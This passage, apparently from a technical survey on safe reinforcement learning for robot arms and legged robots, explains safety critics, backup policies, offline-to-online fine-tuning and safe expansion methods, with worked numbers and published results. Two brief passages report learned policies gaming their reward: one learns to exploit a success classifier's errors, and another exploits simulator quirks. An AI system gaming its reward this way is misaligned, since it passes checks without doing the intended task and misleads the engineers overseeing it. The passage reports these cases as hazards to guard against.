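| Task | Recorded steps | Recorded steps in violation | Later violations with the backup in control |
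|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Maze with camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot, obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In the simpler block task, the critic nearly always detected the danger, but the backup policy then took over too late or failed to prevent the violation. The planning version did much better on this task, perhaps because it could compensate for errors in the critic. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. An engineer who logs which policy was in control at each violation can therefore tell which part to improve.

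In the simpler block task, performance dropped sharply without pretraining, but freezing the critic and the backup policy afterwards did much less harm. Pretraining worked well with only 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a simulated driving map. A pretrained safety critic kept violations near zero, while one learned during training still reduced them by 87% compared with a standard learner and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian one.

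### Conservative safety critics

Recovery RL works only as well as the critic's estimates, and a critic can easily underestimate the danger of an action it has rarely seen. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore trained a critic to overestimate danger. They reversed the sign of CQL's penalty, which gives the same formula as for the offline cost critic:

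estimated risk = target risk + α · (π/β − 1)

Suppose the Bellman target for a push is a risk of 0.05, α is 0.1, and the policy chooses the push 2.5 times as often as it appears in the data (π/β = 2.5). The estimate becomes 0.05 + 0.1 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.20. A threshold of 0.10 rejects the push, although it would have accepted the target value of 0.05.

As with the offline cost critic, the overestimate holds only on average over the policy's actions, so the filter can still allow a dangerous action that is less common among the policy's choices than in the data.

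The algorithm has no backup policy. If the critic rejects an action, the algorithm samples others from the same policy, up to 100 in all, and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. This works if the policy sometimes proposes something safe. If the connector has jammed and all 100 proposals are pushes of various strengths, the arm will execute whichever push has the lowest estimated risk.

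The threshold also changes during training:

threshold = (1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per trial. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is only 0.0002. If recent failures exceed the limit, the threshold becomes negative and no action passes, so the algorithm always takes the least risky proposal it can find. A Lagrangian penalty based on the same critic also makes the policy itself less likely to propose dangerous actions. The paper also proves a bound on the probability of failure after each update.

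#### Experiments and remaining failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, a point and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it, or push a block without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared the method with constrained policy optimization, a fixed penalty for failure, an unconstrained learner, and a version of Eysenbach and colleagues' recovery method. On average over four runs, the conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward.

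Failures continued even when the team set the limit, χ, to zero, because the critic starts out inaccurate and can learn to predict failures only from examples of them. With nonzero limits, the failure rate usually dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each. At ten actions a second, that is almost seven hours of practice on a real arm.

For the walking robot, every method also began with a policy that could already stand. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that without such help, their approach will fail when a task is too hard at the start. The algorithm can use existing recordings of failures, which could shorten the dangerous early period.

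### Taking over when the critic is uncertain

A conservative critic raises its risk estimates for actions that are overrepresented in the policy's choices. The critic in *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) outputs a predicted risk and a separate measure of how much evidence supports it. The backup policy takes over if the risk is too high or there is too little evidence.

The network describes its evidence with three numbers, and the uncertainty is

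uncertainty = b / (n · (k − 1))

where n behaves roughly like the number of past observations behind the estimate, and b and k describe how much those observations vary. With b = 1 and k = 3, the uncertainty is 0.05 at n = 10 and 0.5 at n = 1. The threshold in the real-robot experiment was 0.45, so the second value would trigger a takeover even at a low predicted risk. In a check on 200 recordings from one failure region, uncertainty fell as the critic trained on more of them.

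In the real task, which was similar to the connector example, a Franka arm had to insert a USB connector without using excessive force or entering marked areas of a circuit board. Shithil and Liu trained the backup policy offline with TD3+BC on 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures. They reasoned that a backup policy learning by trial and error in those positions could cause the damage it is supposed to prevent.

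Each method then ran for three practice sessions of three hours each. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per session and the final success rate.

| Method | Unsafe events | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SERL's learning method, no safety critic | 56 | 71% |
| Backup policy triggered by a standard safety critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, triggered by risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, triggered by risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

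The last three rows used the same backup policy, so the drop from 32 to 15 unsafe events comes from the uncertainty measure. The result also shows how often an efficient learner does something unsafe on a contact task, which Luo and colleagues did not report for SERL. Fifteen events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. The gains in simulation were smaller, and SEVI had only 13% fewer unsafe events than the standard safety critic in a task with a nut and a peg.

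The critic's accuracy explains part of what remains. In familiar conditions, it flagged 82% of the unsafe USB trials and cleared 86% of the safe ones. If 20 of every 1,000 trials were heading for a violation, the critic would catch about 16 of them at these rates and raise about 137 false alarms. About nine in ten takeovers would then interrupt a trial that was going well, so a backup policy needs to be harmless as well as effective. With unfamiliar objects in view or the cables rearranged, the critic flagged only 57% of the unsafe trials.

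Another option is to predict several steps ahead with a learned world model, as *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) does for manipulation on real robots. Shithil and Liu warn that a model trained on few failures can predict a good outcome in unfamiliar situations, which would lead the software to accept an unsafe action.

### How takeovers distort learning

Recovery RL uses an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that the policy being trained did not choose. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm for training walking robots in simulation, cannot do this directly, because it assumes that the policy being trained chose every action. It runs that policy, then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less.

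Suppose the task policy controls the arm for 20 steps, the connector starts to jam, and the backup policy spends ten steps withdrawing and realigning it before the task policy seats it. If the log contains the actions the arm carried out, PPO makes all of them more likely, including the backup policy's ten, which the task policy didn't choose and might almost never choose. This pulls the task policy towards the backup's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour suits the task. If the log instead contains the task policy's proposals for those ten steps, PPO reinforces actions that were never carried out and did not cause the outcome. This relabelling makes sense in Recovery RL because its critic can treat the backup policy as part of the environment, but *SafeExplorer* identifies it as a source of error in PPO.

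Importance sampling does not solve the problem either, because many backup controllers are deterministic. They have no spread of action probabilities to divide by, so the importance weight is undefined.

#### Leaving the backup policy's actions out

SafeExplorer (2026) changes PPO so that only the task policy's own actions contribute to the gradient, the direction in which the algorithm adjusts the network. The software defines a safe region, for example by how far a robot's height and tilt are from standing upright. The task policy acts inside the region and the backup policy outside it. The gradient is then

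average over trials of [ sum over steps inside the region of ∇ log π(a | s) ] × total reward

This works because the probability of a whole trial is the product of the probabilities of the task policy's choices inside the region, the backup policy's choices outside it, and the world's responses. Only the task policy's probabilities depend on the network that PPO is adjusting, so the others vanish when the algorithm differentiates the logarithm. Steps under the backup's control still affect the total reward, so an approach that caused a jam is penalized for the lost time, even though the withdrawal adds no terms to the gradient.

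This gradient is unbiased for the combined performance of the two policies, which differs from the performance of the task policy alone. The practical algorithm also keeps PPO's usual approximations, so the proof of unbiasedness applies to the gradient formula but not to every update the algorithm makes.

Two additions make up for the steps that the formula discards. The first gives the ordinary critic a target for states where the backup policy takes over. If the backup needs k steps to return the robot to the safe region, the target is γ^k times the value of the state where the robot re-enters. In one of the tests, a takeover lasted 159 steps on average. With γ = 0.99, a takeover of that length reduces the value by about four fifths, which gives the task policy an incentive to stay inside the region.

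The second addition trains the task policy to copy the backup policy's actions, but only from takeovers that did not end in a fall.

#### Falls during training

The experiments used three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane; Ant, a four-legged robot; and a model of the Unitree Go1. The table gives the number of falls in a full training run, averaged over ten runs.

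| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO with a backup policy and Recovery RL's relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than standard PPO, which takes no safety measures. Its advantage over the constrained methods is less consistent. Constrained policy optimization had about as few falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, though it earned less reward (1,153 on Ant, compared with 2,698 for SafeExplorer). On Go1, it fell more often than standard PPO and ended with 0.96 falls per episode, against a budget of 0.05.

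The second row tests only Recovery RL's relabelling rule, without the learned safety critic or the off-policy algorithm that the rule was meant for, so it is not a fair test of Recovery RL.

The results also do not show that removing the bias reduced the falls. A version that treated the backup's actions as the policy's own fell 11, 5.2 and 3.4 times as often as SafeExplorer, but it also lacked the two additions. With the corrected gradient alone, reward on HalfCheetah was the lowest of any version. On Ant, copying successful takeovers made the largest difference. All ten runs with it reached the success threshold, and no version without it had more than two runs that did.

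Go1 fell 830 times in the equivalent of about 44 hours of robot time, or about once every three minutes. A real robot of this kind would need protection against falls or a policy that had already learned to walk in simulation.

#### With the backup policy switched off

After training, the team froze each policy and ran it without the backup. On Ant, the SafeExplorer policy earned an average reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times. The next best version earned 1,215 and fell 460 times, while standard PPO earned 299 and fell 939 times. The SafeExplorer policy had therefore learned to stay upright largely without the backup. On HalfCheetah, the best versions earned similar rewards.

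On Go1, SafeExplorer again had the highest reward without the backup policy, but it performed worse than it did with the backup. At the end of training, after 16 million steps, the backup policy was still controlling the robot about 5% of the time.

### The limits of a backup policy

SafeExplorer starts with a trained backup policy, and training it caused 168 falls on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. Counting those falls, the reduction in falls shrinks from 255 to 21.3 times on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2.0 times on Ant and from 21 to 2.8 times on Go1. Training the backup adds fewer falls per task if several tasks share it, and fewer falls on the real robot if it learns in a simulator and transfers well. A hand-written controller may avoid these training falls entirely.

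A backup policy can also increase the number of falls. On Ant, 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall. Software that hands over control early will often do so when the task policy would have recovered by itself. If the task policy would fall in 5 of 100 early takeovers and the backup falls in 9, handing over control nearly doubles the number of falls. *SafeExplorer* reports an extreme case from Walker2D, another simulated two-legged robot, where weak backup policies led to about three times as many falls as standard PPO and prevented the robot from learning the task.

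The paper recommends measuring how often the backup policy succeeds before training anything else. For the connector arm, the engineer could place scrap connectors at awkward angles, start the withdrawal from each position, and count how many come out undamaged. The starting positions should resemble those the task policy will reach, because a withdrawal that works from a straight approach may bend the pins of a tilted connector.

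*SAC-Loco* (2025) builds this test into the safety critic of a walking robot. It starts the robot in recorded dangerous states, runs the backup policy from each one, and trains the critic on whether the robot recovered. The critic then predicts whether the backup policy can still save the robot, so the software can decide when to switch. These training labels go out of date if the backup policy or the robot changes, for instance through wear.

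Shithil and Liu observed that early in training, control can pass back and forth repeatedly between the main and backup policies when the robot is close to danger. The connector arm might push, withdraw and push again at the same bad angle, which wears out the socket even if no push exceeds the force limit. Capping the number of takeovers per trial would stop this, and the arm could wait for a person once it reached the cap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) objects more generally that backup policies add controllers and switching logic that are not trained together with the main policy. It proposes a single critic that evaluates safety several steps ahead and corrects the action directly.

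The backup policy may also have to stay on the robot permanently. *SafeExplorer* treats it as a permanent part of the system, and the SEVI paper states that the method's learned components cannot guarantee zero violations. An engineer who wants to remove the backup to save computing power should first test the robot without it in a simulator or on scrap parts. A low takeover rate is weak evidence that removal is safe, because the few remaining takeovers may be the ones that prevent damage.

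## Continuing to learn on the robot after offline training

A policy trained on recordings can already seat some connectors, and practice on the real arm should improve it. This sequence is called offline-to-online fine-tuning, and in many experiments the policy gets worse at first. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, distinguish "unlearning", an initial drop in performance from which the policy may recover, from "forgetting", which destroys what the policy learned offline and makes recovery nearly impossible.

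In a simulator, a temporary drop in success rate wastes only computing time. Suppose the offline policy on a real arm seats the connector in 65% of trials, and its success rate falls to 20% for the first 200 trials of practice. The arm then fails 90 more times than it would have if the policy had been left unchanged, and any of those failures may bend a pin.

### Why performance drops

The first cause is a critic whose values are on the wrong scale. Offline, a pessimistic critic only has to rank actions correctly. If it rates a gentle push at 2 and a clumsy one at 1, the policy chooses the gentle push, even though their true values are 6 and 3. When the arm tries the clumsy push while exploring in live practice, the critic raises its estimate for that push to 3, above the gentle push's 2. The policy then shifts to the clumsy push and tries the gentle one less often, so the critic is slow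 to correct its estimate for the gentle push.

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that the success rate of conservative Q-learning (CQL) on a simulated pick-and-place task fell when live practice began, then recovered over the same period in which the critic's values rose to their true range. The problem was worst with narrow recordings. In a maze task, CQL's performance dropped and did not recover when all the recordings followed one scripted route, but it did not have this problem when the recordings were varied.

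The second cause is that the live policy reaches states missing from the recordings. Suppose the connector ends up 1 mm to the left of any recorded position. The next state is worth 6, but the pessimistic critic's estimate is 1, so the Bellman target is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 when it should be 5.94. This low value enters the targets for earlier steps. Keeping CQL's penalty lowers the values of untried actions further. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. In a simulated kitchen task, when they stopped training on the recordings, both CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) fell to nearly 0% success and stayed there.

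Pessimism can also slow learning after the critic has recovered. An arm whose critic penalises unfamiliar actions will rarely try the slight twist that would seat a tilted connector. Removing the penalty allows such trials but also harmful ones, so the engineer must rely on the controller's limits and the backup policy to prevent damage.

### Calibrated Q-learning

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) puts a floor under the pessimism. It changes the penalty in CQL's training loss to

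α · (average of max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)) over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions)

V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. The software can estimate it by adding up the discounted rewards that followed each recorded state. When Q falls below V_ref, the maximum of the two is V_ref, which doesn't depend on Q, so the penalty stops pushing Q down.

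In the example, suppose the operator's trials from this position had an average return of 4. CQL lowered its estimate for the gentle push to 2, but Cal-QL stops lowering it near 4, so the clumsy push, worth 3, no longer looks better. A third push worth 5 would still look better, so the policy's return could drop from 6 to 5. The floor therefore protects mainly against behaviour worse than the operator's, and it is low if the operator performed poorly. With a neural network, this protection is approximate, because training cannot enforce the floor for every action in every state.

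Nakamoto and colleagues show why the critic needs both a floor and some pessimism. They split the policy's shortfall from the best possible value into two parts:

shortfall = (best value − critic's highest estimate) + (critic's highest estimate − policy's true value)

Excessive pessimism increases the first part, and overestimation increases the second. For an idealised version of the algorithm, the total shortfall over K rounds of practice is provably at most about K times the gap between the best policy and the reference policy, plus a term that grows with √K. If the operator, as the reference policy, seats 90% of connectors and the best policy seats all of them, the first term of this bound allows 10 unseated connectors per 100 trials. The proof covers only reward, so it does not limit the number of bent pins.

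The experiments used 11 simulated tasks, including navigating mazes, doing kitchen tasks and controlling a five-fingered hand. The table gives average scores out of 100. Regret is the average shortfall during practice, on a scale where 1 is the worst.

| Method | Before practice | After practice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL throughout | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then soft actor-critic without pessimism | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
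| Soft actor-critic with the recordings, no offline training | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

The third row shows that simply removing pessimism when practice begins can leave a policy worse than before. Cal-QL's advantage came from practice, since its offline scores were no better than those of CQL and IQL.

A safety critic could have the same scale problem with the sign reversed. If pessimism has raised a familiar push's estimated cost from 0.1 to 0.4, a new push with a measured cost of 0.3 looks safer than the familiar one. Cal-QL does not address this, because its floor applies to reward.

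### Mixing old and new data

RLPD, the method introduced in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023), skips offline training. It starts with an untrained policy and draws half of every training batch from the recordings and half from live practice. Suppose the connector arm has 17,000 recorded steps and 1,000 new ones. Sampling evenly from all of them would put about 14 new steps in a batch of 256. RLPD includes 128, so the critic learns quickly from what the arm has just done.

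This mixture alone can make the critic's values grow without limit. RLPD prevents that with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size before they reach the last layer. The critic's output then cannot exceed the length of the last layer's weight vector:

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

If ‖w‖ is 12, the critic cannot rate any movement above 12, however unfamiliar it is. If a seated connector is worth 10, a rating of 12 is still too high, but the error can't keep growing. Unlike CQL, this limit leaves the policy free to try new actions. RLPD also trains a large group of critics and makes many updates per step. Ball and colleagues report improvements of up to 2.5 times over earlier methods on simulated benchmarks.

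RLPD's performance doesn't drop at the start because its policy is untrained. On three simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that it even overtook Cal-QL policies that had trained offline and kept training on the recordings. Its disadvantage on hardware is that the untrained policy makes its worst movements at the beginning. SERL is based on RLPD, and the clamp in its controller is especially useful when the first movements are close to random.

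### Collecting warm-up data with the old policy

Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL) keeps the offline policy and critic but discards the recordings. The robot first runs the offline policy, unchanged, for 5,000 steps. The algorithm then starts updating both networks using soft actor-critic with ten critics, four updates per step and no pessimism.

The warm-up steps contain the states the policy actually visits and the results of its actions there. The critic can use them to correct the scale of its value estimates before exploration takes the arm elsewhere. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that 5,000 warm-up steps worked better than 5,000 steps from the recordings. WSRL's performance still dropped at first but recovered quickly. Without the warm-up, it did worse or varied much more between runs.

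The team also tested WSRL on a Franka arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The recordings, about 17,000 steps of mixed quality, came from an earlier training run. A policy trained on them with Cal-QL succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of practice, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. Given the same recordings, SERL succeeded in none of 20 trials after 50 minutes, often because the arm drifted into unfamiliar positions and stopped. SERL had done far better on insertion tasks with human demonstrations, so the comparison may depend on the kind of recordings.

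After twenty successes in a row, the true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The reported results also include only success and time, not violations. The warm-up is only as safe as the policy that performs it. For the connector arm, a 5,000-step warm-up is 50 trials of 10 seconds each, and a policy that fails 35% of the time would fail about 17 of them before learning anything.

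WSRL is the most attractive choice when the offline policy is good enough to run on the robot and the engineer wants fast improvement. Cal-QL can provide WSRL's starting critic, and is also useful alone if the engineer prefers to keep training on the recordings. RLPD is the simplest of the three and suits a sturdy robot or a task where early mistakes do little harm.

Cal-QL, WSRL and RLPD can all fail when the recordings consist of a few successful demonstrations, because the data has too little variety for the critic to learn what goes wrong. *ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that Cal-QL alone, trained on 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 0% of attempts on every real-robot task tested. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) found that all three methods ended with 0% success on two simulated tasks, placing a can in a bin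 and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Recent systems for real robots therefore usually start by imitating people.

### Results on real robots

#### ConRFT

ConRFT begins with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The offline stage combines Cal-QL's loss with an imitation loss that pulls the policy towards the demonstrated actions. During practice on the robot, ConRFT drops Cal-QL's pessimism, trains on equal parts old and new data, and keeps the imitation loss at a lower weight.

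Chen and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with a Franka arm, including putting bread in a toaster, inserting a wheel into a chair base and hanging a decorative knot. Practice took 15 to 90 minutes per task, and each result comes from 20 trials. The average success rate rose from 39% to 96%. Wheel insertion, the task closest to the connector example, rose from 35% to 80%. The table compares methods after the same number of practice episodes.

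| Method | Starting point | Human corrections | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Untrained policy | Yes | 32% |
| HG-DAgger (imitates the corrections) | Imitation policy | Yes | 65% |
| PA-RL (imitates actions improved by a critic) | Imitation policy | No | 71% |
| ConRFT | Imitation policy and critic | Yes | 96% |

The offline critic made the transition from offline training to practice on the robot easier. In two tasks, policies that started without it needed more human interventions early in practice. The team attributes this to forgetting. The critic did not improve the starting success rate, which was 39% both with it and with imitation alone.

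A person kept the robot safe by taking control when it was about to collide or press too hard. The imitation loss discouraged sudden changes, and an impedance controller carried out the movements. The paper tracks how often people intervened but does not report violations in its main results. It notes more collisions when HIL-SERL started from scratch but gives no numbers. Intervention rates cannot replace a count of violations, because an operator may step in before or after damage occurs, depending on how quickly they react.

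The reward came from a classifier that detected success from images, and Chen and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit its errors. For example, a connector resting on top of its socket might look fully inserted, and the arm would then learn to leave it there.

#### Q-functions from imitation policies

Dodeja and colleagues obtain a critic from an imitation policy without offline reinforcement learning. Their method, Q2RL, assumes that people choose better actions more often, in the proportion e^(Q/α). Rearranging this gives

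Q(s, a) = V(s) + α · log π(a | s) + α · H(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the imitation policy chooses action a in state s, and H(s) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. To estimate V(s), the robot runs the imitation policy for some trials, and the software averages the resulting rewards. The critic's scale therefore comes from actual rewards, which avoids the mismatch that a pessimistic critic causes.

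Suppose the imitation policy makes a slow push 80% of the time and a harder one 20% of the time, V is 6 and α is 1. The entropy is 0.50, so the slow push has a value of 6 − 0.22 + 0.50 = 6.28 and the harder one 6 − 1.61 + 0.50 = 4.89. As with CQL, the harder push would have the higher value if the recordings came from a hurried operator who usually pushed hard.

The method keeps two copies of this critic. One stays fixed and rates the imitation policy's action, while the other learns from practice and rates the new policy's action. At each step the robot takes the action with the higher rating, so the arm can use the imitation policy for the approach and the new policy for the final push.

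The team trained a Franka arm on three tasks for up to 2.5 hours each, starting from 50 to 100 demonstrations, and tested each method in 20 trials. In peg insertion, Q2RL succeeded every time, 1.4 times as often as the imitation policy. In pipe assembly, it succeeded 3.75 times as often. The success rate doubled in the third task, sorting parts into a tray, where the team had added parts to the bins after recording the demonstrations.

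This study mentions violations during peg insertion, where an earlier method called IBRL twice pressed so hard against the board that the robot shut down with a fault. Q2RL caused no such faults. Like Q2RL, IBRL chooses between an imitation policy and a new one, but its critic starts with random values and can score an arbitrary movement higher. This could plausibly explain the faults, but two events against none is weak evidence, and the robot's fault threshold would miss a force that bends pins without stopping the arm. Q2RL's other protections were an impedance controller and an imitation loss that kept the new policy close to the old one.

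In simulation, WSRL succeeded at opening a door 100% of the time, compared with 87% for Q2RL. But WSRL's policy had learned movements that exploited the simulator and would not have been feasible on a real robot.

#### RL-100

For most of their practice, the other two systems keep the policy fixed during each batch of trials and update it between batches. *RL-100* starts with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a movement over several steps, and trains it to imitate people. In each round that follows, the robot runs the current policy, the software adds the results to the recordings, and offline reinforcement learning produces the next policy. Training ends with a short phase of live learning.

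Before accepting an update, the software uses a learned model of the task and a critic to predict how well the updated policy will perform. The predicted score must exceed the current policy's by at least 5%. If the current policy scores 20, the software rejects a candidate that scores 20.5 and accepts one that scores 21. This check happens before the robot moves, but it is only as reliable as the learned model.

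The eight tasks included pouring, folding towels and boxes, and unscrewing a nut. The average success rate was 68% after imitation, 92% after the offline cycles and 100% after live learning, so most of the gain came before the live phase. Each task had at least 50 test trials at each stage. Only one task, a bowling game, has a published practice curve. Performance on it did not drop when live learning began, and success became consistent after about 190 trials.

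Perfect test results do not include failures during practice. Across all tasks, the robots performed 3,965 trials over 45 hours in the offline cycles and 3,037 over 40 hours in the live phase. If the live trials had failed at the 8% rate measured just before them, there would have been about 250 failures. A person could end a trial early for safety, but the algorithm gave it the same reward of 0 as a timeout, and the main results do not count these stops separately. The reward also penalised jerky movements. The team judged it unsafe to test a faster version of the policy on removing an orange from a juicer, because that version made sudden jumps in position while in tight contact.

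#### RECAP

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method the company Physical Intelligence used to improve a large vision-language-action model. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The software then checks whether each action brought the robot closer to success than expected.

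Suppose the network predicts 40 remaining steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 25. The robot has made 15 steps of progress in 10, an advantage of +5. If the second prediction is 38, the advantage is −8. The software marks actions whose advantage is above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative. It then trains the model to imitate all of them, with the mark as an extra input. When the model controls the robot, the software always sets the mark to positive, so the model produces the kind of action that made good progress. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the corrections contain no mistakes.

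In each round, RECAP retrains the original pretrained model on all the task data collected so far. Amin and colleagues found that this prevented the policy from drifting over several rounds. It also keeps a bad update from becoming the starting point for the next one.

The tasks were folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On the hardest ones, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Experts watched some practice attempts and could take over, while others ran unsupervised. The evaluation measured successes per hour and success rate, but didn't count violations separately. An espresso attempt counted as the same kind of failure whether the robot dropped the coffee holder, spilled something or was too slow.

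### Keeping the pretrained policy fixed

A more cautious option is to leave the pretrained policy unchanged and train a small component on top of it. If this training goes badly, the engineer can restore the original policy by switching the component off.

In residual learning, a second policy adds a limited correction to each action:

action = pretrained action + correction, with the correction no larger than a set limit

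Suppose the pretrained policy moves the gripper 5 mm down, and the learned correction is limited to 1 mm in each direction. The arm can learn to move down between 4 and 6 mm and to shift sideways by up to 1 mm, which may be enough to correct a small misalignment. It cannot learn to withdraw 5 mm from a jammed socket, because that would take a correction of 10 mm. Dodeja and colleagues point out that engineers have to tune the limit for each task.

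Small corrections can add up to a large force. If the arm is already pressing with 15 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, an extra 1 mm at each of ten steps moves the target 1 cm further and adds 10 newtons, so the controller still has to clamp the offset.

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces DSRL, a method that trains a small policy to choose the noise from which a large diffusion policy starts. Normally this noise is random. If the steps that turn noise into movement add no further randomness, the same noise in the same state always gives the same movement. DSRL treats the diffusion policy as part of the environment. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the small policy, and leaving the large network unchanged saves much computation.

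For example, some noise values might make the connector arm approach from the left and others from the right. If the right-hand approach succeeds more often, DSRL can learn to choose it every time. But if every noise value leads to a hard push, DSRL cannot produce a gentle one. Balaji and colleagues used DSRL for their cereal-box task, which had the smallest gain of their three tasks. Extreme noise values that the policy rarely met in training may produce strange movements, so the engineer should limit their size. *OGPO* (2026) describes a stronger variant that samples several noise values, uses the one its critic rates highest and also imitates choices from successful trials. This variant is still limited to movements that the fixed policy can make.

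ConRFT, an intermediate case, updates the part of the network that produces movements but not the part that processes images. Chen and colleagues note that the policy therefore can't improve its perception during practice, which could matter if a new connector looks different from those in training.

### Recognising a bad transition

The engineer should decide before practice begins what will stop it. A force above the limit justifies stopping to inspect the arm, even if the success rate is rising. A drop in success is harder to judge because it may be chance. If the offline policy succeeds 65% of the time, it has only about a 2% chance of succeeding 8 times or fewer in 20 trials, so a result that low justifies a pause. The count should exclude trials that a person rescued, since Chen and colleagues note that interventions can make a policy look more successful than it is.

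The critic can give an earlier warning. If it predicts an average return of 6 and the arm achieves 3, or the reverse, its scale is wrong. Zhou and colleagues also found that the critic's error on new data can stay small while its error on the old recordings grows, so a plot of the training loss alone would look normal. The engineer should set some recordings aside and regularly check the critic's values and errors on them. Other warning signs are more frequent takeovers, rising peak forces and an arm that stalls in unfamiliar positions.

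Once practice has stopped, the engineer can restore the last policy that worked and the critic saved with it. If only the policy is restored, further training with the faulty critic will soon make it worse again. The data from the bad period are still useful, because training the critic on them teaches it which actions failed.

Next, the engineer runs the restored policy without updating it, as in WSRL's warm-up, and trains only the critic on the results until its predictions match the returns. Practice can then resume with fewer updates per step, for example one instead of four, so that the policy changes less before new results arrive. If performance drops again, the engineer can keep the policy fixed during each batch of trials and test every new version on scrap connectors, or train only a small correction to the policy.

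## Widening the range of behaviour known to be safe

A connector arm that keeps to movements its engineer already trusts may never get faster. To improve, it has to try speeds and forces not yet shown to be safe. Safe expansion methods start with behaviour that the engineer has good reason to trust, and they model the uncertainty about everything else. The robot then tries only what would stay within the safety limit even in the worst plausible case. Each trial reduces the uncertainty, so the robot can try a wider range of behaviour next time.

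### Expanding from one safe setting

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this principle to the settings of a controller. Suppose the arm presses connectors home at 1 cm/s and the engineer wants to go faster. The safety score is the margin between the peak force and the 20-newton limit, and the engineer requires a score of at least 2 newtons. At 1 cm/s the score is at least 5. If the engineer also knows that the score changes by at most 10 newtons for each cm/s, the speed can safely change by

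(5 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.3 cm/s

The arm can therefore try 1.3 cm/s. The result of that trial permits another increase, and so on:

| Speed tested (cm/s) | Score is at least | Further increase allowed | New maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 1.30 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 1.50 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 1.65 |
| 1.65 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 1.67 |

The steps shrink near the limit, so the arm can find the highest safe speed without exceeding it. But staying within the limit depends on the assumed maximum rate of change. If the true rate were 20 newtons per cm/s, the first increase could lower the score from 5 to −1, which is a violation.

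Because measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and an uncertainty range for each setting. The range is narrow near settings the robot has tested and widens further away. A setting counts as safe only if the low end of its range meets the requirement.

The algorithm also has to choose which safe setting to test next. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), SafeOpt considers settings that might perform best and settings that might enlarge the safe set, and tests whichever has the most uncertain performance. Suppose the minimum acceptable performance is 2, and the model predicts 6 to 7 for a medium spring stiffness, 5 to 8 for a soft one and 2.5 to 5.9 for a stiff one. The stiff spring cannot be the best choice, because the medium one scores at least 6. But its range is the widest, and a good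 result could show that even stiffer springs are safe, so SafeOpt tests it next.

The quadrotor paper applied this method to the controller of a four-rotor drone. The safe set initially contained only controller parameters that the team already knew to be safe, and new parameters counted as safe if the drone's performance with them stayed above a threshold. This definition treats poor flying as unsafe even if the drone does not crash.

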